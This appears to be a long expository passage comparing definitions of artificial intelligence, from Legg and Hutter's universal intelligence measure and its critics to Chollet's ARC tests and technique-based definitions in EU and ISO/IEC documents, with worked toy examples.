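Legg and Hutter's formula leaves the choice of reference machine open, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two agents. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine, so an environment with a short program on one machine may need a long program on another. In the toy calculation, the generalist beat the specialist because describing A took only 3 bits and B took 5, while C took 10. On another machine, C might take 3 bits, A 10 and B 12. The specialist, which succeeds only in C, would then score 0.125, and the generalist about 0.013.

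### A machine on which doing nothing is intelligent

The standard reply from mathematicians is that any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, or compiler, so switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity, K, by at most the compiler's length. This is usually good enough for prediction. Someone who uses K to guess a computable sequence bit by bit will make a limited number of mistakes, and switching machines raises that limit by at most a constant.

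Hutter later helped to show that agents have no such protection. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a "dogmatic prior". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, and AIXI takes its prior from the reference machine. The construction uses any rule π that a computer can follow, such as "always do nothing", and an environment ν that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. Leike and Hutter design a reference machine on which ν has such a short program that it starts with a weight of 1/2, while the ordinary mixture gets only ε/2, where ε can be arbitrarily small.

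Suppose ε is 0.01. An AIXI built on this machine then faces the following calculation after each step.

- As long as it has followed π, ν and the ordinary mixture have predicted exactly the same perceptions. No evidence can separate them, so the odds in favour of ν stay at 100 to 1.
- If it departs from π, it gets nothing with a probability of about 0.99, and at best the full reward of 1 otherwise. Its expected reward is therefore below 0.01.
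- If it keeps to π, it can expect whatever π would ordinarily earn.

AIXI will therefore follow π unless the reward it can expect from doing so falls to about 0.01 or lower. For example, if π correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence, AIXI will keep earning a third of the available reward, although random guessing would earn half.

The standard reply fails here because an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed right. If an agent starts out convinced that an untried action is disastrous, it never tries the action and so never learns otherwise.

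Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about Υ, each using a different pair of machines. They discount later rewards instead of capping the total, but their scores also lie between 0 and 1.

| Machine that AIXI uses | Machine that defines the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic, in favour of a terrible π | Ordinary | AIXI follows π and scores close to the minimum |
| Ordinary | Rigged so that AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action to full reward for ever | AIXI scores close to 0, and agents that start differently score close to 1 |
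| Dogmatic, in favour of π | The same dogmatic machine | AIXI has the top score, but it mostly copies π, so π scores almost as high |

In the last case π can be any computable rule, so there is a machine on which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour possible. If only a fixed number of steps count towards the agent's reward, there is another machine on which all agents are exactly equally intelligent. Every program on that machine begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and because all such strings are equally likely, every action leads to the same expected reward.

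### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter had anticipated part of the problem. They conceded that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by counting its internal states and symbols. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The dogmatic machine looks contrived, since somebody has to build the punishment into it on purpose, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural.

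But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt that looked for a stable set of probabilities over machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, but no such set exists. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and an agreed standard machine can each imitate the other with a short compiler. This rule can still admit a dogmatic machine. With ε at 1/1000, the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The compiler in the other direction has to include a description of π, but that description is very short if π is "do nothing". The rule also requires someone to choose the standard machine.

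Averaging over all machines does not remove the arbitrary choice either, because someone must still decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that average this way and proves that they have the same range of possible priors as predictors that use a single machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that, for prediction, the choice of machine matters little provided everyone agrees on one suitable machine. Agreement would make scores comparable, but it would not show that the agreed machine ranks agents correctly.

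Even for prediction, the constants can be large. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which deals with trained predictors, changing the machine preserves the form of the performance guarantee but can increase an environment's weight by a factor of up to 4^c, where c is the largest difference in complexity between the two machines. If c is only 10 bits, that limit is about a million. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice of machine may be more than a theoretical nuisance. They suggest training a predictor on as much data as possible from sources people care about, which would replace an abstract machine with a sample of the real world.

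No other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. This holds however the environments are weighted, but it is no reason to prefer AIXI, because Leike and Hutter prove that it is true of every agent. Wherever an agent first acts differently from another, some environment rewards its choice for ever and punishes the other's. Leike and Hutter also discuss agents with extra exploration, which can escape a bad prior but must sometimes try actions they have good reason to think are very harmful or dangerous.

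These results mean that Υ is a family of measures, one for each machine, though not every comparison is arbitrary. The claim that one agent is more intelligent than another is safe only if it holds on every machine that people would seriously propose. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an extension of the theory, still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI never comes to act optimally.

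### Sampling programs instead of computing Υ

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every kind of regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. By the same argument, someone could build a system that passed a fixed list of intelligence tests without being intelligent.

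This is a fair defence of the definition, but a measure that nobody can estimate would be of little use to engineers. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore built a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating each environment's complexity, K, by generating environments at random. If a fair coin decides each bit of a program until the program ends, any particular 20-bit program has a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Short programs therefore turn up more often, in the proportion the definition requires, so the tester only has to run the agent in each sampled environment and average its rewards without weighting them. An earlier test, the C-Test, estimated complexity directly for letter series such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m). According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol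 program that way took more than two trillion program runs.

Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, for the reference machine. The symbols move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write, and start or end a loop. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random value, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle, the program receives the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, then an observation. They discarded programs that never read or never wrote anything, and those that needed more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. The first bit of every program determines whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, which guarantees that an agent acting at random has an AIQ of zero.

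They tested six agents, which the table lists from lowest to highest score in episodes of 100,000 cycles. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for those of the last agent.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how valuable each action is after each observation |
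| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same, and adjusts its own speed of learning |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it takes a long time to learn its more complex model. MC-AIXI consistently scored higher when it could simulate more futures. A longer memory in its model seemed to help only up to about eight steps, but the margin of error was too wide to be certain. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape, swapped the order of reward and observation, or discounted later rewards.

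This is encouraging, but the variations were all minor changes to one machine. Legg and Veness call the result a single data point, though they take some comfort in BF being the first machine they tried. They note that a machine resembling the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. They expect an agent as powerful as AIXI to do well on any machine if it can practise on sampled environments first. Practice would probably help AIXI on a test designed to penalise its first action, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior might not try anything new during practice either.

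Each of the six agents either was a general learner or had no skill, so the test did not check the claim that a specialist such as Deep Blue ranks below a simple learner. It also involved no people. Legg and Veness discuss a related experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning program. They suspect that its environments, which contained simple random patterns, suited algorithms better than humans.

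### Why should simple environments count most?

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that Υ is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it performs in the simpler ones. An agent could therefore do very badly in nearly every environment and still be rated highly intelligent.

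Under any set of weights, a finite group of environments will dominate to some extent, because if infinitely many weights add up to 1, a finite number of them must already add up to 0.999. Legg and Hutter can only choose which environments belong to that group.

Alexander replaces the weights with an election, in which each environment counts as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. With finitely many environments, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out every reasonable way of combining the votes except letting one environment decide everything. With infinitely many, there are other ways, and each corresponds to an ultrafilter, which is a list of the groups of environments whose agreement settles the result. For any group, the list contains either that group or the group of all other environments, but not both. If two groups are on the list,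 so is the group of environments they have in common.

This method lets Alexander prove results that nobody has proved for Υ. For example, suppose a team acts like agent A if its first observation is an even number and like agent B if that number is odd. If A is more intelligent than A′ and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′. With Υ, an agent could score higher overall by winning heavily in the half of the environments where the team doesn't use it, despite losing narrowly in the half where the team does. Replacing both members with more intelligent agents might therefore make the team less intelligent.

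But the method overcorrects. If no single environment can dictate the result, no finite group of them can either. There are only finitely many environments of 100 bits or less, so if each has one vote, these simple environments have no influence at all. Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can write down an ultrafilter of this kind explicitly, and different ones rank agents differently. Alexander regards this variation as an advantage, because different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence. But it makes his method depend on an arbitrary choice too, and he admits that Υ is easier to compute with.

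The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They reject Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor because they find "simplicity" vague and see no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real. They also cite recent machine learning research that justifies preferring simple hypotheses as a way to learn well, without assuming that the truth is simple.

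Their own speciality, missing data, shows how the preference can mislead. Suppose that 80% of the patients in a trial return for a check-up, and 60% of those have recovered. The data show only that the recovery rate for all patients lies between 48%, if none of the missing patients recovered, and 68%, if they all did. A bigger trial with the same dropout rate would not narrow that range. The simplest assumption, that the missing patients are like the others, puts the rate at 60%. Legg and Hutter could normally reply that evidence will correct their starting weights. In this case there is never any evidence about the missing patients, so the starting assumption permanently determines the answer, much as a dogmatic prior does.

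Dominitz and Manski note that Υ has the form of one standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which maximises the average outcome under some set of probabilities. Two other rules need no probabilities. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. The rules give different answers in the toy example.

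| | Specialist | Generalist | Rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (Υ) | about 0.001 | about 0.091 | Generalist |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0.1 | Generalist |
| Largest regret | 0.6 | 0.9 | Specialist |

However, neither alternative can replace Υ over all computable environments, because all agents would tie. Some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst outcome is zero. For any agent, other environments reward only a long series of actions that the agent is very unlikely to take, so every agent's largest regret is practically 1. Critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorem say that equal weights would not help either. The theorem states that every method performs the same when averaged equally over all problems of a certain kind, and some have argued on this basis that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem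 does not apply to their measure because its weights are unequal.

So the measure needs some bias, and the dispute is over whether it should favour simplicity. For Dominitz and Manski, an intelligent decision-maker considers a realistic range of possibilities, without ruling out too much or too little, though they admit that "realistic" is hard to define. Legg and Veness similarly consider a complex reference machine that simulates the real world, where each challenge would be as probable as it is in reality. Genewein and colleagues also allow for a version restricted to tasks that interest humans now or in the future. Such a measure would better reflect usefulness on Earth, but it would no longer be independent of what humans value.

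### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Υ doesn't account for how much computing an agent does, so AIXI gets the top score even though no physical machine could run it. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which makes such agents irrelevant. *On the universal definition of intelligence* presents Wang as following Legg and Hutter, but Wang had published a nearly identical version of his definition in 1995, and Legg and Hutter discuss it.

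Under Wang's definition, an intelligent system has to cope with problems for which it lacks the facts, memory or time to find the best answer. AIXI does not qualify because it has unlimited resources. Block's table of conversations does not qualify either, because its programmers prepared every reply in advance and it has nothing to adapt to. This matches the common intuition that the table is not intelligent, an intuition Legg and Hutter had to set aside.

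Four of the five test systems fail Wang's definition because they do not adapt: the thermostat, the chess program, the medical expert system and the printed scorecard. The chess program lacks the time to search every line of play, but it handles that limit the same way in every game. The chatbot adapts within a conversation, although its trained numbers stay fixed. A regression that the bank reruns after each repayment also adapts, but only to one kind of problem. Wang's definition therefore depends on how a system operates over time as well as on its results, and it excludes some software that companies and engineers have long called AI.

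Legg and Hutter reply that mentioning limited resources in the definition is either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are unavoidable, every real agent has them anyway. If they are avoidable, because someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also observe that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

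The rat is a good argument against scoring agents by intelligence per gram of brain, but Wang's definition does not score agents higher for having small brains. It treats scarcity as the condition in which intelligence operates. Even if every real agent meets that condition, it is not clearly superfluous, because it affects which designs researchers take as their ideal. Someone who starts from Υ will try to approximate AIXI, while someone who starts from Wang's definition will look for good ways to decide what to ignore. Legg and Hutter agree that efficiency is a key goal of AI research, but they keep it out of the definition.

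The two sides also disagree about what a definition is for. In a commentary on Wang's paper, Rapaport objected that a theory of intelligence does not define a research field, an objection that applies equally to Υ. As an account of intelligence itself, Wang's definition is closer to how animals and people have to think, but it has no formula, so it can't be used to determine which of two adaptive systems is more intelligent.

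A further problem is that AIXI is incomputable, so it does not belong to the class of computable environments it considers. Genewein and colleagues point out that it cannot represent itself as part of the world or take account of other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this with a framework for agents that live among other learning agents. The framework places agents in a more realistic setting, but it does not assume, as Wang does, that they are short of time and memory.

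### Efficiency at learning, and the ARC tests

Legg and Hutter say that Υ rewards one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns quickly in an environment will collect more reward there. But Υ does not account for what the agent learned before the test. One program might play a new card game well after a hundred rounds, while another needs a million practice rounds beforehand. If the tester sees the programs only after they have practiced, they may look equally good.

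François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes this as the central problem and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The definition has three main quantities:

- generalisation difficulty, or how much a task differs from what the system has already met;
- priors, the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts to learn;
- experience, the relevant information that it takes in while learning.

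Chollet considers a system more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill on harder tasks, with less prior knowledge and less experience, averaged over a range of tasks. He does not claim that this range covers every computable environment. A chess program that uses a formula written by its programmers has much prior knowledge and acquires no skill of its own, so its strong play does not count as intelligence.

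Chollet also devised a test, ARC, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The first two versions consisted of these fixed puzzles, while the third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games with no stated rules or goals. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions a player needs to work out and win a game it hasn't seen before. For each level an AI completes, the scorers divide a human baseline by the AI's number of actions and square the result, so an AI that takes 40 actions against a baseline of 20 earns 25% for that level. The organisers wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that they hoped this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn.

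AI systems have improved quickly on these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the contest on the second version scored 91.25% in the results published on 4 December, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning team on ARC-AGI-3, which had been out only since March, scored 72.56%.

Commercial models have scored even higher under some conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. EconoTimes, a news site, reported in October that the same model reached 99.9% with a different setup, called a Provider Adapter. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal.

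An earlier experiment suggests why the arrangement matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when the record grew long. Its scores tripled, though its trained weights did not change. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Anyone measuring how efficiently an agent learns therefore has to decide whether its memory is part of the agent, because ARC-AGI-3 scores differ greatly depending on that decision.

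The high scores show that AI systems can now learn unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people. They do not establish how intelligent the systems are by Chollet's definition, because the score counts actions during the game and leaves out the vast amount of text and practice used in training. People also bring years of experience to the test, but nobody has measured the two kinds of preparation on one scale. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task, which is another aspect of efficiency, closer to Wang's concern with resources than to Chollet's concern with experience.

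Any particular set of puzzles also falls short of the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about general AI, warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. It praises the organisers for justifying their changes publicly, but notes that scores on the first and second versions are not directly comparable. The interactive games broaden the test somewhat, but they are still two-dimensional puzzle games, and a perfect score on them is weak evidence that a system could learn to run a hospital, for example.

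Chollet's definition has the same problem with reference machines. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) traces it to Legg and Hutter's and calls both highly subjective because they treat intelligence as a property of software. Software affects the world only through whatever interprets and runs it, so a different interpreter can turn the same program into a different agent. The paper's preferred definition measures adaptability objectively, as the ability to complete a wide range of tasks.

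*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) makes Υ a special case of a broader definition. It defines an intelligent system as one that generates new examples of a concept from the examples it has seen, and it uses a set of tests to measure how well the new ones fit. If the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment" and the test is the reward earned, the result is intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense. The broader definition can also cover a program that draws convincing pictures of cats without pursuing any reward, but someone has to choose the concepts and the tests, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose a machine.

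## AI as a set of techniques, from logical rules to neural networks

To separate AI from ordinary software using a definition of intelligence, someone must first choose a reference machine, a set of tests or a threshold. Technique-based definitions avoid that choice because they classify systems by their methods. These definitions came later. Boucher (2019), in *How artificial intelligence works*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the earliest definitions concerned whether a machine's results appeared intelligent, and that "AI" has since become an umbrella term for a wide range of methods.

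### The case for listing methods

AI researchers organise much of their publishing, teaching and hiring by method, under headings such as planning, machine learning and knowledge representation. For *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) read 55 documents from 1955 to 2019 to develop a working definition for the European Commission's AI monitoring service. They found no agreed definition, but the same topics kept coming up, so they took an existing general definition and made it usable by adding a taxonomy and a list of search keywords. The taxonomy's five core domains are reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception. The last two are abilities rather than methods, so the taxonomy divides the field mostly, but not entirely, by technique.

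Methods are also easier to check than intelligence. An inspector can find out whether a program contains a neural network by reading the design documents and code and asking for the training records, without running the program in many environments or deciding what its goal is. The check also works on programs that fail. A self-driving car that doesn't recognise pedestrians falls outside a definition that requires success, but an inspector can still identify its neural network.

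The names of methods are useful even to people who can't see the code. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied which AI risks American companies disclose to investors. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and extracted every sentence that named AI or an AI technique or system, along with the sentences around it, which gave them 7,495 passages from the risk sections of annual and quarterly reports. Estimating the intelligence of each company's software would have been impractical at that scale. However, their search terms also included products, such as chatbots and driver assistance, and a search like this misses any company that doesn't name what it uses.

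Perhaps the best argument for defining AI by a list of methods is that the list needs no theory of intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018) calls intelligence "a vague concept", and Samoili and colleagues think definitions based on it give a false impression of precision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) objects to Russell and Norvig's idea of a system that does the "right thing", because a toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread properly. A list of methods excludes the toaster without anyone having to explain what the toaster lacks. It would probably also exclude Block's table of conversations, since finding a stored line is an ordinary database operation.

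### The Expert Group's definition

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group, set up to advise it on AI ethics and policy, published a first definition of AI in December 2018 and a revised one in 2019. Samoili and colleagues quote the revised definition in full and use it as their starting point. It is mostly agent-based and describes an AI system as software, possibly with hardware, that people design and give a complex goal. The system perceives its environment by acquiring data, interprets the data, reasons about them and decides on the best action. The 2019 version also added a sentence about technique, which states that AI systems "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". They can also adapt by analysing how their earlier actions affected the environment.

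The 2018 version mentioned techniques only in a separate paragraph about AI as a scientific discipline. That paragraph listed machine learning, machine reasoning (including planning, search and optimisation) and robotics. The group placed robotics partly outside AI because building robots also requires mechanical engineering.

The sentence on rules and numeric models covers both families but excludes almost nothing. A thermostat follows a symbolic rule, so only the word "complex", which the group left undefined, could exclude it. The Norwegian Government's *What is AI?*, part of its national AI strategy, adapted the definition and dropped that word, then explained that it covers some rule-based systems, depending on factors such as how complex the rules are. Norwegian public offices use many rule-based systems to process cases, and whether these count as AI depends partly on a threshold that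 nobody has set. The Expert Group did describe its 2018 text as a very crude oversimplification, written so that its own members would mean the same thing by AI.

### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set out a common vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022). The standard defines AI only as a discipline, the research and development of AI systems. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A note adds that the system can use various techniques "related to artificial intelligence".

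Together, these entries are circular. They define AI as the development of AI systems, and they describe the techniques that AI systems use as those related to AI. Without the note, the definition would cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. To break the circle, a reader needs to know which techniques count, so in practice the standard depends on a list that its definition doesn't contain.

The standard makes the usual distinction between symbolic AI, which follows explicitly defined rules, and subsymbolic AI, which encodes information implicitly. It defines "inference" as deriving conclusions from known premises. A premise can be a fact, a rule, a model or raw data, so the term covers both kinds of AI. The corrected version of December 2025, which the Slovenian standards body reissued as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), keeps the same definitions of AI and AI system.

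A companion report, ISO/IEC's *Overview of computational approaches for AI systems* (2021), lists the techniques. It divides them into knowledge-driven methods, which run on rules that people supply, and data-driven methods, which include everything from linear regression to deep neural networks.

### What each family does with an input

The two families are easier to compare with an input to follow through each method.

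An expert system that uses forward chaining starts from known facts and applies if-then rules until nothing new follows. Mission Villani (2021), from a French government project on AI strategy, gives the example of a physician's diagnostic rules transcribed into code. Suppose there are three rules:

1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis.
2. If there is a suspicion of meningitis, the case is urgent.
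3. If the case is urgent and the patient is at home, call an ambulance.

The input is that the patient has a fever, has a stiff neck and is at home. Only rule 1 applies at first, and it adds "suspected meningitis" to the facts. Rule 2 then adds "urgent", so rule 3 calls the ambulance. No rule can add anything more, so the program stops. MYCIN worked mainly in the opposite direction, from diagnosis back to facts. Either way, as Mission Villani points out, somebody has to divide the world into fixed categories beforehand, even though something like neck stiffness varies by degree.

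Minimax search, which takes a position and returns a move, is very slow on its own, so chess programs add a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. In the earlier example, move B guaranteed the program at least 0, while move A allowed replies worth +3 and −5. Suppose the program examines B first, then turns to A and finds the reply worth −5. It can drop A without examining the other replies, because the opponent can already hold A to −5 or worse, which is below the 0 that B guarantees. With 30 legal moves in every position, a search six moves deep has to score 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. If the program happens to examine the best moves first every time, pruning reduces that to about 54,000, and the program still finds the same move.

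In Bayesian estimation, the program starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data arrive. Return to the Two Coins Game, and suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that each coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a 70% chance that the coins are fair. The best first guess is one head, which has a 45% chance of being right, against 37% for two heads. The coins then show two heads. Biased coins do that 64% of the time and fair ones 25%, so

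P(biased | two heads) = (0.3 × 0.64) / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.52

With the new probability, two heads has a 45% chance in the next round and one head 41%. The player should switch after a single round.

Decision-tree learning builds a series of questions from labelled examples. For example, a program might be given ten messages, four of them labelled junk. All four came from unknown senders and mentioned a bank transfer. Of the six ordinary messages, one came from an unknown sender and didn't mention a transfer, and two came from known senders and did. For each question, such as whether the sender is unknown or whether the message mentions a transfer, the program counts the mistakes it would make if it sorted the messages by that answer alone.

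| Question | If yes | If no | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sender unknown? | 4 junk, 1 ordinary | 5 ordinary | 1 |
| Does it ask for a transfer? | 4 junk, 2 ordinary | 4 ordinary | 2 |

It puts the question about the sender at the top. Then it repeats the procedure within each group, and finds that asking about transfers separates the five messages from unknown senders perfectly. A new message simply follows the questions down to an answer. (Most real programs use a subtler measure than the number of mistakes, but the procedure is the same.)

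For neural networks, the Expert Group uses the example of a cleaning robot that has to judge from a picture whether the floor is dirty. A real picture contains millions of numbers, but suppose this one contains only two, the darkness of the left half and of the right half, each from 0 to 1. One of two units in the middle of the network computes 2 × (left − right), the other computes 2 × (right − left), and each passes on zero if its result is negative. The output unit adds the two values it receives and subtracts 1, and a positive total means the floor is dirty.

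| Floor | Left | Right | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain on the left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 (dirty) |
| Stain on the right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 (dirty) |
| Dark carpet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1 (clean) |
| Pale tiles | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1 (clean) |

The network responds to contrast, so it doesn't mistake a dark carpet for dirt. A single unit that only adds up weighted inputs can't get all four floors right, which is why networks have layers. In a real network, training finds values like the 2s and the −1, and developers then test the network on pictures that weren't used in training. Some percentage of error always remains, as the Expert Group stresses.

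### Why broad definitions keep both families

AI's initial methods were primarily rule-based, according to ISO/IEC's overview. This is one reason to include rules in a definition of AI, even though most people who mention AI today mean machine learning. A definition limited to machine learning would imply that many of the field's founders never worked on AI.

People who regulate AI have a more practical reason to count hand-written rules as AI. A person wrongly refused a benefit suffers the same loss whether a neural network or a hand-written rule made the decision. A definition that covered only learned models would also be easy to evade. The decision tree above learned that a message is junk if the sender is unknown and it asks for a bank transfer. A programmer might have written the same rule without any data. The two filters could have identical code, so a company could relabel the learned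 one as hand-written.

This weakens the claim that an inspector can check techniques from the code. Sun and colleagues distinguish how developers produce a system from how it operates, and the two give different classifications here. The finished tree is a set of explicit rules, which makes it symbolic by ISO/IEC 22989's wording, but it came from data, and the companion overview lists decision trees under data-driven methods. The inspector would also need the development records. The classification makes no difference to a definition that covers both families, but it matters when a rule treats them differently, as the European Commission's guidance does. According to Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the guidance includes early medical expert systems but excludes software that only executes rules defined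 by people.

Systems that combine methods are even harder to classify. AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, proves theorems like those set in mathematics olympiads. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to derive everything that follows from the diagram, much like the forward chaining above. If the theorem isn't among the results, a language model generates an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again.

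Suppose the engine cannot prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The neural network might suggest adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then use its rules to show that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The network's training also depended on rules, because the developers trained it on proofs that a symbolic engine had generated from random diagrams.

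This system belongs to neither family alone. An ordinary chatbot is just as hard to classify when it answers an arithmetic question by writing a short program and running it. ISO/IEC's overview acknowledges that its categories overlap. Deep learning, for example, may be supervised or unsupervised, and translation software may belong under both language and learning. The overlap doesn't matter for deciding whether something is AI at all, since one listed component is enough, but it complicates statistics on how many companies use each kind.

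### When methods stop looking like AI

Once a machine can do a task reliably, people often stop regarding it as AI. *AI Evaluation* (2014) calls this the "AI effect" and connects it to researchers' use of specialised programs that have no general intelligence. Once such a program solves a task, the task no longer seems to have required general intelligence. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of speech recognition, which many smartphone users now regard as just a tool, and asks whether people still consider expert systems AI. A typical sign of the effect is the phrase "That's not really AI, that's just..." followed by the name of a method.

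The effect makes it hard for a list to match common usage, because usage keeps changing. But it affects the public more than specialists. Nearly all the AI researchers whom Krafft and colleagues surveyed in 2019 still counted Siri as AI. The effect can also be a reason to prefer a written list. A list that names speech recognition still covers it after the novelty has worn off, which is presumably what a regulator wants, since a routine system may affect more people than a new one.

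However, anyone who defines AI by a list of techniques has to decide whether to keep methods that have become routine. ISO/IEC's list includes heuristic search, in which a program uses a rule of thumb to guide its exploration. Similar methods help satellite navigation plan routes, so keeping them on the list means that every navigation device contains AI. Removing them because they are routine would make the list depend on which methods currently seem new.

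Lists of techniques also go out of date by missing newer ones. The learning section of ISO/IEC's overview, published in December 2021, ends with BERT and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019. Within a year, chatbots had made both seem dated. The overview's broader headings have lasted much better, and a modern chatbot still fits under deep learning. *Stop Saying "AI"* suggests a related limit, that some discussion of AI techniques will always require educated guesswork. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites critics of the list in the EU's draft AI Act who feared that it would miss future techniques and that officials could not update it fast enough.

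General definitions can have this problem too. Sun and colleagues found that the OECD at first described an AI model as a representation of the system's environment. Some systems that learn from rewards have no such representation, only a rule for choosing actions. The OECD therefore broadened "model" in its 2024 text to cover almost any function from inputs to outputs. Readers may find this change in meaning harder to notice than a new technique added to a list.

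### A list wide enough to last

Writing a list of techniques in broad terms can keep it from becoming outdated, but broad terms also cover ordinary statistics. The annex to the 2021 draft of the AI Act, as reproduced in *International definitions of AI*, included "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". ISO/IEC's overview includes linear regression, a way of fitting a straight line to data that astronomers were using more than two hundred years ago. Under either list, an ice-cream seller uses AI when fitting a line to last summer's temperatures and sales to decide how much to order.

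This is probably the most serious objection to technique-based definitions, and it has no technical solution. Modern machine learning methods grew partly out of statistics, and there is no point at which one became the other. A list limited to neural networks would exclude the ice-cream seller, but also the expert system and the chess program, and it would need rewriting as soon as someone invented a better method.

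Defenders can reply that a list can be revised, as Samoili and colleagues intended theirs to be regularly. They combined manual reading with software that extracts keywords from AI literature, then checked the results, so they could add new terms as researchers began to use them. The second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, came out in October 2021, about twenty months after the first, and included recent documents. Regular revision is a good answer for people who count AI papers or companies. It is less convincing for a law, because a company needs to know its duties before it spends years building a product, and someone must have the authority to change the list.

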